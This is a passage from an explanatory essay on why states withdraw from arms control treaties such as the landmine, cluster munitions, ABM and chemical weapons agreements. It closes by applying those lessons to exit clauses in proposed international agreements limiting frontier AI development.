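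The Senate had approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it without asking Congress. Thirty-two members of the House sued, but a federal judge dismissed their case in December 2002. An American president can therefore leave a treaty more easily than he can get a statute repealed.

### Why the chemical weapons ban has kept its members

No country has ever left the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it requires only 90 days' notice and does not delay withdrawal for a country at war. The five countries that gave up the landmine ban still belong to the chemical weapons treaty. Ukraine is also still a member, even though the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian soldiers.

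| Treaty | Was the main rival bound? | How could members check? | Did the state's armed forces want the weapon? | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | No | Members' own reports | Yes, in the five states | Five |
| Cluster munitions ban | No | Members' own reports | Yes, in Lithuania | One |
| ABM Treaty | Yes | Satellites | Yes, in the United States | One, which ended it |
| Chemical weapons ban | Yes | International inspectors | Little sign of it | None |
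| Biological weapons ban | Yes | No inspectors | Little sign of it | None |

Lithuania's minister stressed that Russia was not bound, which could explain the exits from the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. But the United States left the ABM Treaty even though Russia was bound by it. Whether a treaty has inspections doesn't explain the withdrawals either. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, although it has no inspectors and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Moscow had violated it.

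The military usefulness of the weapon could explain all five cases. Trained soldiers can protect themselves against gas with masks and suits, and the wind can blow it back at the army that released it. Conventional explosives usually work better. Mines, however, are useful to a small army defending a long border.

Stigma probably also helps keep countries in a treaty, but its effect is hard to separate from that of usefulness, because generals readily condemn a weapon they don't need. Landmines carried a strong stigma, and the campaign against them won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, but the five countries still left the treaty once they thought mines would help them.

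The main exception is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five countries have stayed in it, although nuclear weapons would deter Russia more than any minefield. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. NATO's nuclear powers already protect the five countries, and building a bomb would be slow and expensive, could bring sanctions, and would be hard to hide from inspectors. A government may therefore keep a promise that limits its weapons if allies provide the security it would otherwise seek by breaking it.

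### Exit clauses for AI agreements

Some researchers have used these treaties as models for an agreement to limit advanced AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, signed by China and the NATO countries. Members could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

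*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, is much stricter about withdrawal. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

Finke's clause protects a member that fears an outsider. The draft treaty protects the remaining members from one that leaves, and a state would gain little by withdrawing from it. But a government that leaves because it feels threatened is the least likely to give up its ability to build the technology, and Ukraine has shown that a state can remain legally bound and act as if it were not. The draft's certification rule would therefore work only if the other members could enforce it.

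Governments already regard advanced AI as militarily valuable, so an agreement to limit it would face pressures more like those on the landmine and ABM treaties than those on the chemical weapons ban. If every serious rival joined, Lithuania's justification for leaving the cluster munitions ban would not apply, but a government could still argue, as Bush did when leaving the ABM Treaty, that the agreement stopped its country from building something it wanted.
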